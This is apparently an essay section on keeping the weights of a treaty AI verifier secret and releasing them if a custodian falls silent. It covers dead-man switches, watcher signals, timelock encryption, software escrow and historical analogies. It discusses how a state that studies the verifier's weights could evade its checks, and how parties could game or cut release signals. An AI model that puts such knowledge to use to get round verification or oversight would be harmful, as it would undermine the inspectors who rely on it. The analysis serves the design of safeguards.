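Newer schemes have done worse. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review before Mythos, working largely on its own, found a serious weakness in about 60 hours. Its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the American standards process (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, each of which failed even though its underlying mathematical assumption held. One attack recovered the old decryption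 key in a form of updatable encryption, which is meant to let people change the key on a stored file without decrypting it. Custodians who have to change keys regularly would be safer decrypting the weights in a sealed machine and encrypting them again with AES than relying on that feature.

Sending shares over a network carries a similar risk, since an eavesdropper can store the traffic until better methods exist to decrypt it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards meant to protect such traffic from quantum computers. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack them, and the other three support their security. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the new attack poses no immediate danger and would take far more operations than there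 are atoms in the universe. Martin adds that some data collected today could still do harm if someone decrypted it a decade from now. The parties can avoid this risk by using couriers to deliver shares whenever they issue or refresh them.

The weights may not have to stay secret for decades. IANA chooses a root key that should withstand attack for about five years, and it plans to move to a new algorithm between 2027 and 2029 (*Proposal for a Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*, 2026). An attacker who breaks a retired signing key gains little, because nobody accepts new signatures made with it. A retired verifier stays sensitive for longer, because its successor may have some of the same blind spots. Ten years of secrecy might be enough if the parties train each successor separately on different data.

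For weights that must stay secret longer, the parties could split the whole file with Shamir's scheme instead of encrypting it. Chou and Kliewer's formula implies that each custodian would then store a full terabyte, as much as for a whole encrypted copy. A custodian with one piece would learn nothing about the weights, even if AES were broken. This would suit a retired version that the parties keep for disputes and don't need in a hurry. They would have to deliver the pieces by hand. Keshvari and Chou (2026) show in *Communication and Privacy Trade-Offs in Distributed Storage With Shared Secret Keys* that sending a piece over a public network with the same guarantee takes a secret key as long as the piece, so a courier would have to carry a terabyte to each custodian either way.

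## Release of a copy when a custodian falls silent

If the host of the live site stops cooperating, the other parties need a way to deliver the key to a site that still works. They can arrange this in advance with a dead-man release, which releases a key or a copy unless someone keeps sending a signal to withhold it. Edward Snowden set one up in 2013, after taking secret documents from American intelligence. *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Snowden gave encrypted copies to several people and arranged for some automatic system to send out the key if anything happened to him.

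Suppose that N runs the verifier's only live site and that M, the second neutral state, has a hot standby with encrypted weights. Three watchers, say universities in different countries, each hold a share of the key, and any two shares can start the standby. N sends the watchers a signal every day at noon. If they receive nothing for seven days, they send their shares to the sealed machine in M, which decrypts the weights and takes over the inspections. As with any 2-of-3 key, a single watcher can't block the release by refusing to send its share, or decrypt stolen weights with its share alone.

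### What the signal has to prove

N should sign each signal and include a random number that the watchers sent that morning. Otherwise N could prepare a year of signals in advance, or someone could replay old ones. But a signature proves only that the sender has N's signing key. N's government could turn away every inspection and still send the signal at noon, and so could soldiers who had seized the building. A simple signal therefore protects B if the host goes silent, but not if the host refuses inspections and keeps sending it.

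Signed answers to new test questions would be a better signal, because N can produce them only by running the verifier. N might still answer the tests but refuse the real work, so the watchers should also count a day as missed if N has had A's records for longer than the agreed time without returning a finding. They need proof that the records arrived, such as a receipt with the right hash, because otherwise A could withhold its records and N would be blamed.

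### Who should get the copy

The parties can choose among several recipients or have the custodians destroy the key. Destruction is closer to the original dead man's switch, which stops a machine when the operator lets go. The table assumes that A has persuaded N to shut B out.

| After the silence | Does the refusal still work? | Who gains by cutting the signal | Can the parties undo a false alarm? |
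|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the weights | No, and A's later checks on B become weaker | B | No |
| M gets the use of the key in a sealed machine | No | Neither A nor B, unless one can rob M's site | Mostly, by shutting the standby down |
| The public gets the weights | No, but all later checks become weaker | Anyone who wants the weights | No |
| The custodians destroy the key | Yes, permanently | Anyone who wants to end inspections | Only with another key or a new model |

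Giving B the weights punishes A heavily. Under the earlier guess, the verifier catches 80 per cent of a state's violations, or 30 per cent if that state has studied the weights. If replacing the verifier takes six months, A's detection rate is 50 percentage points lower at each of six monthly inspections of B, equivalent to missing 3.75 inspections. A would be foolish to accept that loss to block one inspection. But B would gain exactly as much by cutting the signal itself and letting A take the blame.

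If the copy is released to M, B gets its inspection without getting the weights, so A gains nothing from a refusal and B gains nothing from faking one. Like any host, M's host could still try to read the weights while its machine is running.

Publishing the weights would permanently end denial of access, but it would let both A and B practise against the verifier. If the parties could accept that risk, they could publish the weights at the start and would not need a dead-man release.

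Destroying every share after a silence protects the weights from a thief who has captured the site, but it gives A an easy way to end the verifier. The parties can limit the destruction to N's site. Its machines would need a fresh permit from the watchers each day and would erase their key if none arrived. Soldiers who cut the site off would soon have only an encrypted file, while M's standby would keep running with the key from the watchers. A false alarm would then require only a restart, because the model would survive. This works only if N's machines erase the key. The 2025 attacks on protected chips give reason to doubt that they would, so the guards around the machines still matter.

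### How long to wait

If the daily signal fails by accident 1 per cent of the time, and failures on different days are independent, the chance of three misses in a row starting on a given day is 0.01³, or one in a million. There are about 365 possible starting days in a year, so a rule that releases the copy after three misses in a row has about a 0.04 per cent chance of a false release each year. With a rule of two misses, the chance is about 3.5 per cent.

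However, failures on successive days usually share a cause. A cut cable stays cut until someone mends it, and a single three-day outage triggers the release. The table therefore includes a 20 per cent chance each year of one serious outage, lasting three days on average. The chance that it lasts at least W days is e^(−W/3). These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on long outages.

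The last column uses the earlier example of A's 30-day training run. B becomes suspicious on day 5, N falls silent the same day, and M prepares its machines during the wait. The inspection then takes five days, plus two to repeat interrupted work. B needs the finding by day 20.

| Waiting period | False release within a year | Added theft risk if M's standby then runs for 90 days | Finding reaches B |
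|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 7.4% | 0.04 points | day 15 |
| 7 days | 1.9% | 0.01 points | day 19 |
| 14 days | 0.19% | 0.001 points | day 26 |
| 30 days | 0.001% | almost none | day 42 |

If the release gives B the weights, the second column is also the yearly chance that B gets them by accident. A seven-day wait then exposes the weights about as much as an extra live site, which carries a risk of 2 per cent a year. A fourteen-day wait would be much safer, but the finding would arrive too late to stop A.

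The length of the wait matters far less for a release to M. Even a three-day wait adds only 0.04 percentage points of theft risk a year, because a false alarm exposes the weights at only one guarded site for 90 days. Most releases triggered by false alarms would also be useful. If a flood closed N's site for a week, the parties would want the standby running anyway, and they wouldn't have to prove whether the silence was an accident or a refusal. They would need that proof before they could fairly punish A by giving B the weights.

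The model probably understates how long a serious outage can last. Thirteen days after the Daejeon fire, only about a quarter of the halted systems were working again. N could report the fire by satellite phone within an hour, but it could not send answers to test questions until the verifier was running again.

The watchers should also add up missed days over a month or two, just as the parties would add up downtime before starting any standby. Otherwise N could stay silent six days out of every seven without triggering a release.

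### Reasons to cut the signal

The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had received some of the documents, said the arrangement was meant to remove any incentive to kill Snowden. A security design has to allow for several adversaries at once, and Schneier thought Snowden had overlooked the danger that someone who wanted the documents published might kill him to trigger the release.

Readers of Schneier's post replied that the arrangement gave the American government a reason to protect Snowden from everyone else. Another reader doubted that a foreign state would want the documents made public, since it could question him and keep the answers to itself. Both replies depend on who receives the material. If N's silence would give B the weights, A has a reason to help N stay online, and A may be powerful enough to do it well. But B needs to cut N's signal only once, and A can't protect the signal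 if it doesn't know how B plans to cut it.

Cutting the signal may also be easier than stealing the weights. A thief has to get a large file past limits on outgoing data, whereas B only has to block a short message for a week. The message's best protection is that it is only a few bytes long, so N can send it by cable, satellite, radio and through its embassies, and an attacker has to block them all.

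Keeping the watchers secret would make them harder to attack but would weaken the deterrent. In a mailing-list exchange about Snowden, StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, pointed out that an adversary can check how an open-source program will behave but not whether a lawyer has received private instructions. If the adversary learns who the lawyer is, it can interfere. Neither A nor B would sign a treaty that let strangers release the weights, so both would probably insist on knowing who the watchers are. The watchers therefore have to withstand attack without relying on secrecy.

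### Several watchers, warnings and human confirmation

With several watchers, one broken connection or one dishonest person can't cause a release. Suppose each watcher independently fails to receive the signal on 1 per cent of days. At least two of three would then miss it on about 0.03 per cent of days, and on three days in a row about once in 100 million years.

Extra watchers don't help with an outage at N, because all three would see the same silence. The 7.4 per cent in the table stays almost the same with three watchers or thirty. To lower it, N would need another live site where it could run the verifier.

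It would help more for the watchers to publish a notice after the first missed day, giving the time of the planned release. N could then look for another way to send its answers, and A and B could each send diplomats to see what had happened. Thieves would also learn from the notice when M was about to decrypt the weights, but so would M's guards, and thieves could learn the date from the treaty anyway.

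People can recognise accidents that a counting rule can't. If a panel spots nine out of ten accidental outages and cancels the resulting releases, then with a three-day wait, false releases fall from 7.4 to 0.7 per cent a year. But if the panel believes one false excuse in five, A's refusal succeeds a fifth of the time, and A can improve those odds by threatening the panel's members. One of Schneier's readers suggested a similar panel for Snowden. Its members would hold parts of a divided key and could disable the switch by majority vote. The reader accepted that they might disable it wrongly.

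For a release to M, the parties could let the panel postpone the start once, by 48 hours, but not cancel it. With a basic wait of six days, the longest delay would be eight days and B's finding would still arrive on day 20. A release that gives someone a readable copy can't be reversed, so it should never happen without human approval.

### Escrow agents for software

Businesses have used a similar arrangement for decades. A company that buys a program usually gets a version its computers can run but not the source code, which programmers need to repair it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the buyer may have a program that nobody can fix. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, a firm that keeps it and may release it to the buyer only under conditions set in a contract.

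The buyer can typically ask for the code's release if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops trading or fails to maintain the program as promised. The agent then notifies the supplier, which has a set number of days to object. If it objects, the agent usually keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides. Deposits can be incomplete or out of date, so agents also offer to test whether the deposited code produces a working program.

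This procedure suits a dispute between companies because a court can confirm an insolvency and a buyer can often wait a few months. A shared verifier needs a faster procedure. If an objection could freeze the release, A would object every time, and its training run would be over before an arbitrator ruled. A treaty body could instead start M's standby first and hear the objection while it runs. That would be reckless with a supplier's source code, because the buyer would have read it before the objection was settled, but M can run a sealed verifier without giving B the weights.

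The parties would also have to trust the escrow agent. An agent with an unencrypted copy would be another custodian like N, so it would be better to give the agent one share of the key. The testing service is also worth adopting, for the same reason that backups need restoration tests.

### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers have looked for ways to release a secret without relying on an agent's promise. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed locking a key behind a calculation that takes a known amount of time. Simply using a key short enough for one computer to find in a month by trying every possibility would not guarantee the delay. A thousand computers could divide the possibilities and finish in under an hour, and a lucky guess could end the search at any moment.

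The maker of the puzzle multiplies two secret primes to get n. The solver squares a given number, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this on each result many times. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers hardly help. The maker hides the key by adding the final answer to it.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and the solver must start from 2 and square eight times modulo n. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25 and 9. If the key is 20, the maker publishes 20 + 9 = 29, and the solver subtracts 9 to recover the key.

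The maker can find the answer faster because it knows that (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Eight squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁸, or 256, and 256 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore the same as for 2¹⁶, which takes only four squarings. With primes hundreds of digits long, this method replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand. A solver would have to factor n to use the shortcut, so the maker must erase the primes afterwards.

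Once set, a puzzle needs no watcher or honest agent, but it measures work, not time. In 1999 Rivest published LCS35, a puzzle meant to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of calculation on an ordinary PC chip, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. He had to do all of the roughly 80 trillion squarings. Rivest said that the challenge itself remained unbroken, but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much more than he had predicted. MIT CSAIL records that a second team finished on 10 May 2019, less than a month after Fabrot, and needed only two months because it used a new squaring method on specialised hardware.

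The second team was therefore about 21 times as fast as Fabrot. Rivest and colleagues had expected consumers' machines to be within a small factor of the speed of those that large intelligence agencies could buy. If a treaty used a puzzle that took an ordinary chip ten days, a state with hardware like the second team's would solve it in about 11 hours. A and B could reduce the gap by both using the fastest hardware available, but neither could be sure what the other had built in secret.

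Someone also has to run the computation that solves the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues note that a ten-year puzzle opens after 15 years if nobody starts solving it until five years after its creation. They thought puzzles might be best for delays of less than a month. That is long enough for a verifier's waiting period, but the solver can start on the day it receives the puzzle, whether or not N is still sending its signal.

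### Timelock encryption from a public network

The same 1996 paper describes a second method. Independent agents each publish a new secret at fixed times, say every hour. A user splits a key into shares and asks each agent to encrypt one share so that only a future secret will open it. The agents don't have to store anything for the user. Recovering the key takes a set number of shares but not all of them, so the method can tolerate some agents disappearing or selling their secrets early.

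In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) built a working system along these lines from an existing network, the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that jointly produce random numbers for public use. Its members hold shares of a secret number and regularly sign the number of the current round, which corresponds to a particular time. Once the signature for a round appears, anyone can use it to decrypt files locked to that round.

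The calculation uses a pairing, a function e that combines points on two curves so that e(xG, yH) = e(G, H)^(xy). Let G be a fixed public point and let H be the point that stands for a future round. The League's public key is sG. To lock a file, the user picks a secret random number r, publishes rG and encrypts the file with a key derived from

e(sG, H)^r = e(G, H)^(sr).

When the round arrives, the League publishes its signature, sH. Anyone can then calculate e(rG, sH), which equals e(G, H)^(sr), and use it to open the file. The League doesn't need to know that the file exists, and the person who locked it can't stop it from being opened.

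Users no longer depend on the speed of anyone's computer, but they have to trust that most of the League's members stay honest and online. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the League had 23 members and a threshold of 13. Any 13 dishonest members could calculate every future signature and open all the locked files at once, and losing any 11 would stop the releases. No cloud provider hosted more than 30 per cent of the members, and the network had run without interruption since August 2020. A quantum computer would break the encryption, so the method is a poor choice for anything that has to stay secret for decades.

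An attacker can exploit the network without stopping it. drand's *Security Model*, which describes the software that the League runs, explains that someone who controls one member and blocks just enough of the others can supply the last missing share. With 23 members, this means blocking ten. The attacker then decides when the signature appears and can use it before anyone else does. If A did this to a network that held the key for B's standby, A could delay the release for as long as it kept the blocked members offline.

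McClurg (2025) reports in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that, from June 2024 until February 2025, a bug let one operator send commands in the name of the others. A rogue operator could have removed the other members one by one, lowered the threshold and recovered the whole secret key. McClurg says that such an attack would have been obvious and that nobody used it on any major installation. Developers had reviewed every line of the 70,000-line revision and paid for an audit of its changes to the cryptography, but the flaw was in ordinary code outside the cryptography.

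The network can also close. In March 2023 the League launched fastnet, a faster service that people could use for timelocks. Users soon found that its signatures didn't follow a technical standard, and the members voted to replace it. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, warned that members would delete their shares at the shutdown, so files locked to a later date would never open. The League couldn't contact the people affected because it didn't know who they were. It first planned to shut fastnet down in December 2023, and drand later gave users until 31 October 2024. A treaty body that locked its only spare key to such a network could lose that key through a decision unrelated to the treaty. It could run its own network instead, but A and B would then also have to agree on the network's members.

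### Releasing on silence instead of on a date

Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* points out that it is hard to see how mathematics could detect a killing and decrypt files in response. Puzzles and timelocks depend instead on whether a date has passed or enough work has been done. If N locks its key share until 31 January and gives the locked share to B, B can open it on that day even if N has never missed a signal.

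Gailly and colleagues describe a way around this for money. An owner locks the private key to an account until a future date and, if the transfer proves unnecessary, moves the funds before then, so the key is released to an empty account. A verifier's weights can't be moved like this. N can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key, but B may have kept the old encrypted file, which the old key still opens.

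The parties can renew the lock only if B never holds the locked share. Each day, N could send the watchers a new locked share that opens after seven days, and they would delete the previous one. Each delivery also serves as the daily signal. If N falls silent, the last locked share opens a week later and the watchers pass it to M. N should divide each locked share among the three watchers so that any two parts are enough to rebuild it, but a single watcher who secretly kept old parts could not use them.

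This still relies on the watchers to decide whether a release is due. Two dishonest watchers could keep their old parts and open a share every day, even if N never fell silent. But the timelock prevents even all three together from opening a share before its week is up.

Gailly and colleagues also suggest that a network could sign a description of a condition once the condition is true. A treaty network could sign the statement "N has sent no valid signal for seven days", and that signature would unlock the share. The members would then have to judge facts as well as check the time, so they would be doing the same job as watchers, with better cryptography. B could try to deceive them or cut them off from N, just as it could with three universities.

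With all of these methods, the parties can't check in advance that the right secret is inside. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can't tell before the release date whether the locked shares contain anything genuine. N could lock up random numbers, and B would not find out until it needed the verifier. To prevent this, the sealed machine that creates the key could also produce the locked shares, with A, B and N all present.

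### WikiLeaks' encrypted file

A public release can also happen by accident if the encrypted file is already in circulation. In 2010 the publisher WikiLeaks had more than 250,000 American diplomatic cables, many with the names of confidential informants. Its founder, Julian Assange, gave the cables to the Guardian journalist David Leigh by briefly placing an encrypted file on an obscure website and telling him the password, according to NDTV (2011). Some months later, WikiLeaks posted a large archive of its earlier publications so that they would survive attacks on its website. The archive included the encrypted file, under the name z.gpg.

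Leigh's book about WikiLeaks, published in February 2011, printed the password. The Guardian later said it had understood the password to be temporary. Stöcker (2011) reported in *Leak at WikiLeaks* that people connected the password with the file in August, and that soon anyone with some computer skills could read all the unedited cables. WikiLeaks then published the complete set itself.

This release was an accident, not a planned dead-man release. *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* (Schneier, 2011) reports that WikiLeaks also had an "insurance" file in public circulation but said the two files had different keys. The accident still shows how a dead-man release can go wrong because, as in the LastPass breach, nobody could change the password on copies that strangers had already downloaded.

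If the parties put encrypted weights on public servers so that nobody could block a release, anyone with a printed or stolen key could decrypt them. The parties can avoid this by keeping the files only at the standby sites and never using a key for a second purpose. They would also need to tell everyone who handles a key share that it does not expire when the inspection ends.

### Britain's letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

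Nuclear states have planned for their own governments falling silent. A new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy them unread, so the public has never learned what instructions any of them contained.

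The commander may open the letter only after deciding that Britain's government is gone. The exact checks are secret. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of them is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but outsiders can't confirm how much weight it has. A national radio station is a sensible signal in some ways, since many people would notice and repair an ordinary fault. The letter transfers a decision to people who already have the missiles, much as a key release lets M use a file it already holds.

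The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. It could launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast firing orders to its nuclear missiles. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, leaders had to activate the system in a crisis, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the high command had to fail before officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. Some other accounts describe the system as fully automatic. Russian commanders have since said that it still exists, but its present condition and rules are secret.

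If Yarynich was right, silence alone could not fire the missiles. A treaty body can take a milder version of this precaution. For a readable copy, the watchers could require a missed signal, a refused inspection and human approval before release, so that cutting a cable would not be enough. For a standby in a sealed machine, so many conditions would do more harm than good, because A could keep B waiting by blocking any one of them.

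The Soviet leadership also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter American planners who did not know it existed. A and B would both know about a dead-man release, since both would have to approve its rules before either gave up its share of control.
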